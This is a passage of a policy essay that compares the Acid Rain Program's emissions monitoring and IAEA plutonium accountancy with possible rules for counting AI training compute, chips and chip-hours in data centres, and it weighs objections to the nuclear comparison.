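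A compute regulator could copy this rule almost directly. If a data centre with 10,000 H100s lost its logs, the regulator could count every missing hour as training at the chips' full peak speed:

10,000 × 24 × 3,600 × (989 × 10^12) ≈ 8.5 × 10^23 FLOP a day

After about 12 missing days, the site would be counted as having reached the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Short gaps could receive an average value instead, so that an honest operator isn't penalized for a brief software fault. A substitution formula leaves less to argue about than the November 2026 export rule, under which the supplier decides whether it has resolved a red flag. But the formula requires a reliable count of the chips, because nobody can assign a maximum value to a chip that isn't on the register.

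### Compliance and cost

Power plants had 100% compliance with the programme in 2021 and 2022, according to EPA's *2021 Power Sector Programs* (2023) and *Power Sector Programs Progress Report* (2024). Their sulphur dioxide emissions in 2022 were 93% below the 1995 level.

These results are only partly due to the meters. Many coal units have closed or switched to gas, and other air-quality rules have also reduced emissions. Allowances are now so abundant that few companies trade them, and plants can easily hold enough to cover their emissions each year. The compliance rate is therefore better evidence that plants report and settle their accounts than that the cap still limits their emissions.

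In its cost statement, EPA estimates that monitoring costs about $162 million a year in labour and $123 million in equipment and services, in 2024 dollars. Across roughly 3,200 units, that is about $88,000 per unit each year, or roughly the price of three H100s at $30,000 a chip. EPA itself spends about $1.3 million a year on reviewing reports and audits, plus $2.5 million on its data systems.

The government can spend so little because the plants pay for the meters and software does most of the checking. EPA plans for no more than five field audits of its own a year, and up to ten by each state or local permitting authority. A compute regulator with a few dozen staff could work similarly if it received standard electronic logs. The EU's AI Office currently receives mostly documents that people have to read.

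### Eight kilograms in eight tonnes

Nuclear inspectors can't rely on an hourly total, because what matters is whether any material has disappeared. The IAEA divides each plant into areas in which operators can measure everything that enters, leaves or stays. At the end of a period, the accounts for an area give

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and finishes with 570 kg, then 30 kg is unaccounted for. Some imbalance is inevitable in plants that handle large amounts, as the Japanese campaign group CNIC explains in *Data*. But 30 kg is nearly four times the 8 kg of plutonium that the IAEA treats as a "significant quantity", roughly what someone might need for one bomb.

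The difficulty is worst at reprocessing plants, which dissolve used reactor fuel in acid to extract plutonium. Japan's plant at Rokkasho could produce up to 8,000 kg a year, according to Greenpeace's *New Japanese plutonium plant to increase proliferation risk* (2002). A measurement uncertainty of 1% on that amount is 80 kg, ten times the significant quantity. The missing 30 kg in the example could easily be a measurement error.

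Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives the formula for the smallest loss that inspectors could expect to detect:

detectable loss = 3.29 × relative uncertainty × throughput

The 3.29 comes from two requirements. To keep false alarms to 5%, inspectors must ignore any shortfall smaller than 1.645 times the error, or about 132 kg here. For them to detect a real loss 95% of the time, it must exceed that alarm level by another 1.645 times the error, which brings the total to about 263 kg for the 8,000 kg plant. In 1990, the physicist Marvin Miller calculated 246 kg for Rokkasho, using a slightly lower throughput. If somebody took exactly 8 kg, the alarm would go off about 6% of the time, compared with 5% if nothing were missing.

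Monthly accounts would help because a month's throughput is only 667 kg, which lowers the smallest detectable loss to about 22 kg, still nearly three significant quantities. But a thief could take less each month, and an instrument that always reads slightly low would repeat its error in every account. Large data-centre owners pose the same problem in compute accounting, since a whole training run can be hidden in a small percentage of their chip-hours.

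### Missing plutonium in Japan and Britain

In January 2003, Dawn reported that Japan's reprocessing plant at Tokai had extracted 206 kg less plutonium than officials had estimated the fuel contained. An official attributed most of the gap to measurement problems and miscalculation. According to Lyman, Japan later said that 106 kg had gone into liquid waste, 12 kg was stuck to pieces of fuel casing and 29 kg had decayed into another element. That left 59 kg unexplained, which is more than seven significant quantities. Lyman doubts that anyone could have measured the other amounts so precisely.

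At a nearby fuel factory, plutonium powder had collected inside sealed work cabinets. By 1994 the accounts were about 69 kg short, and the instrument for measuring the powder had an uncertainty of about 15%. The operator eventually spent $100 million removing and replacing equipment, which reduced the shortfall to less than 10 kg.

Britain's Thorp plant provides stronger evidence that material accounts can reveal losses. A broken pipe there leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium. Nobody was looking for a loss, but the plant's safeguards department noticed an anomaly in its figures before any safety instrument revealed the leak. Detection took eight months, however, and the target for detecting a missing 8 kg of separated plutonium was one month.

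### Seals, cameras and surprise visits

Better measurements can't close the whole gap, so inspectors also look for signs that someone has moved material. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Reprocessing Plants* describes how seals and cameras keep an earlier measurement valid. An inspector measures a container once and seals it. If the seal is intact and the recording is uninterrupted at the next visit, the inspector doesn't need to measure the container again.

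Inspectors also check how the plant operates. They compare the building with its drawings to find undeclared pipes, and sensors track liquid from tank to tank. Operators can also file declarations before they know whether an inspector will come, so that inspectors who visit at random check figures the operator can no longer change.

Metering works best if engineers plan for it before construction. Ehinger and Johnson (2009) report in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* that at Tokai, which was built with little advice from the IAEA, adding data cables later was nearly impossible. At Rokkasho, the IAEA joined in much earlier. It selected just under 100 of the plant's hundreds of tanks as important for safeguards and took part in calibrating them. Even so, engineers found a design fault in a key measuring tank during testing and had to cut out metal parts at great expense.

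Data centres now under construction offer the same opportunity. Builders could include sealed power meters, space for network taps and camera positions at little cost, even if the law did not yet require their use. Seals would also suit chips, because an inspector could count the chips in a rack, seal it and check only the seal next time. The owner would need a quick way to get permission for repairs.

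### Evidence on voluntary programmes

Research on voluntary environmental programmes gives reason for caution about optional tools. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examines Responsible Care, a code of conduct that the US chemical industry's trade association adopted after the Bhopal disaster. Members did not improve their environmental performance faster than other chemical companies, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties.

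The evidence on EPA's 33/50 programme is more mixed. In 1991 EPA asked companies to halve their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 1995, and total releases fell by more than half. *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Khanna and Damon, 1999) credited the programme with a significant reduction among participants. *Can Voluntary Pollution Prevention Programs Fulfill Their Promises?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2007) attributed the fall to a trend that had begun before the programme.

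These studies compare companies that joined with companies that didn't, so they don't directly test voluntary meters against required ones. They could make this comparison only because federal law required factories to report their toxic releases whether or not they joined. An AI company's promise to limit or report its training would be equally hard to evaluate without required data from its competitors.

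Private checking can work well when a false figure costs someone money. Ehinger and Johnson describe how electricity companies in the early days of reprocessing sent their own agents to the West Valley plant in New York. The agents watched important measurements, recorded the data independently and sometimes had samples analysed elsewhere, because the results determined the financial settlement. The IAEA later adopted many of the same procedures. Cloud customers have a similar reason to check the chip-hours on their bills, but both the cloud company and the developer may profit from keeping an undeclared training run quiet.

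### What carries over to chips

| | Sulphur dioxide | Plutonium | AI computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the source move? | No, it is a power plant | Yes, but radiation detectors can guard the exits | Yes, in ordinary freight |
| What can confirm the reading? | Fuel use and sulphur content | Samples and repeat measurements | Electricity use, invoices and saved checkpoints |
| What remains if nobody recorded it? | Fuel records | The material itself | Perhaps nothing |
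| Who sees the figures? | Anyone | Mainly inspectors and governments | Mainly the developer and its cloud company |

The Acid Rain Program covers about 1,100 plants, and the largest AI projects probably run at fewer sites than that. Those sites use measurable amounts of electricity and hardware, and their owners can afford meters. Penalties for missing data should also work well for AI.

Chips are also easier to count than plutonium. The IAEA distinguishes "item" facilities, where inspectors count sealed objects such as fuel rods, from "bulk" facilities, which handle powders and liquids. A chip is an item with a serial number, so a complete count has no measurement error. The computation chips perform is more like a bulk material, and it is harder to measure than plutonium because utilisation varies so much. A regulator can therefore be strict about missing chips but has to allow a larger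 margin for unexplained chip-hours.

A more serious difference is that computation leaves no residue. Investigators at the Japanese fuel factory could open the cabinets and recover the missing powder years later. A chip that trained a secret model last year looks the same as one that ran a chatbot, and its owner can erase the logs and checkpoints. Inspectors can't tell from the hardware how it was used, so the records have to reach somebody outside the company while the work is going on.

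US law prevents power companies from treating emissions data as confidential, so researchers and competitors can look for suspicious figures. Publishing hourly chip activity would be harder because it is more commercially sensitive. The nuclear approach fits chip data better, since a nuclear plant can keep sensitive drawings on site under a joint seal and show them only to inspectors.

A developer may escape a training-compute threshold by splitting a run among providers, whereas a power company gains nothing by spreading its emissions over several covered plants, because every ton needs an allowance. Charging for every chip-hour would remove the incentive to split runs, but it would also burden hospitals and universities whose computing poses no comparable risk.

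### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Some writers reject the nuclear model altogether. Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis titled their 2023 article for Chatham House, a London think tank, *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*.

Nuclear safeguards may not transfer easily to AI. Plutonium has fixed physical properties, so 8 kg means the same in every country and every decade, whereas the models that can be trained with 10^25 FLOP become more capable as algorithms improve. A finished model can also be copied in minutes, so inspectors who find an illegal one may never locate all the copies, while stolen plutonium can be taken back once it is found. States have agreed by treaty to give IAEA inspectors access, but no treaty gives anyone similar access to data centres.

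These are good arguments against expecting an international agency to control AI models as the IAEA controls plutonium. They are weaker arguments against using the IAEA's methods for narrower jobs, such as counting chips, sealing racks and checking declarations at random. A national regulator could use those methods without a treaty, though only at sites within its jurisdiction.

Lyman's criticism of nuclear accountancy itself may be more useful to designers of compute rules. He argues that the IAEA has been too reluctant to treat an unexplained shortage as a breach, which has let some disputes continue for years. He would accept more false alarms for a better chance of catching a diversion. With compute, each false alarm might require an inspection of an innocent company's most valuable secrets, so a regulator could not raise the alarm rate very far. It could still set the consequence in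 advance, as the Acid Rain Program does, with a deadline for explaining each gap and a fixed charge for missing it.
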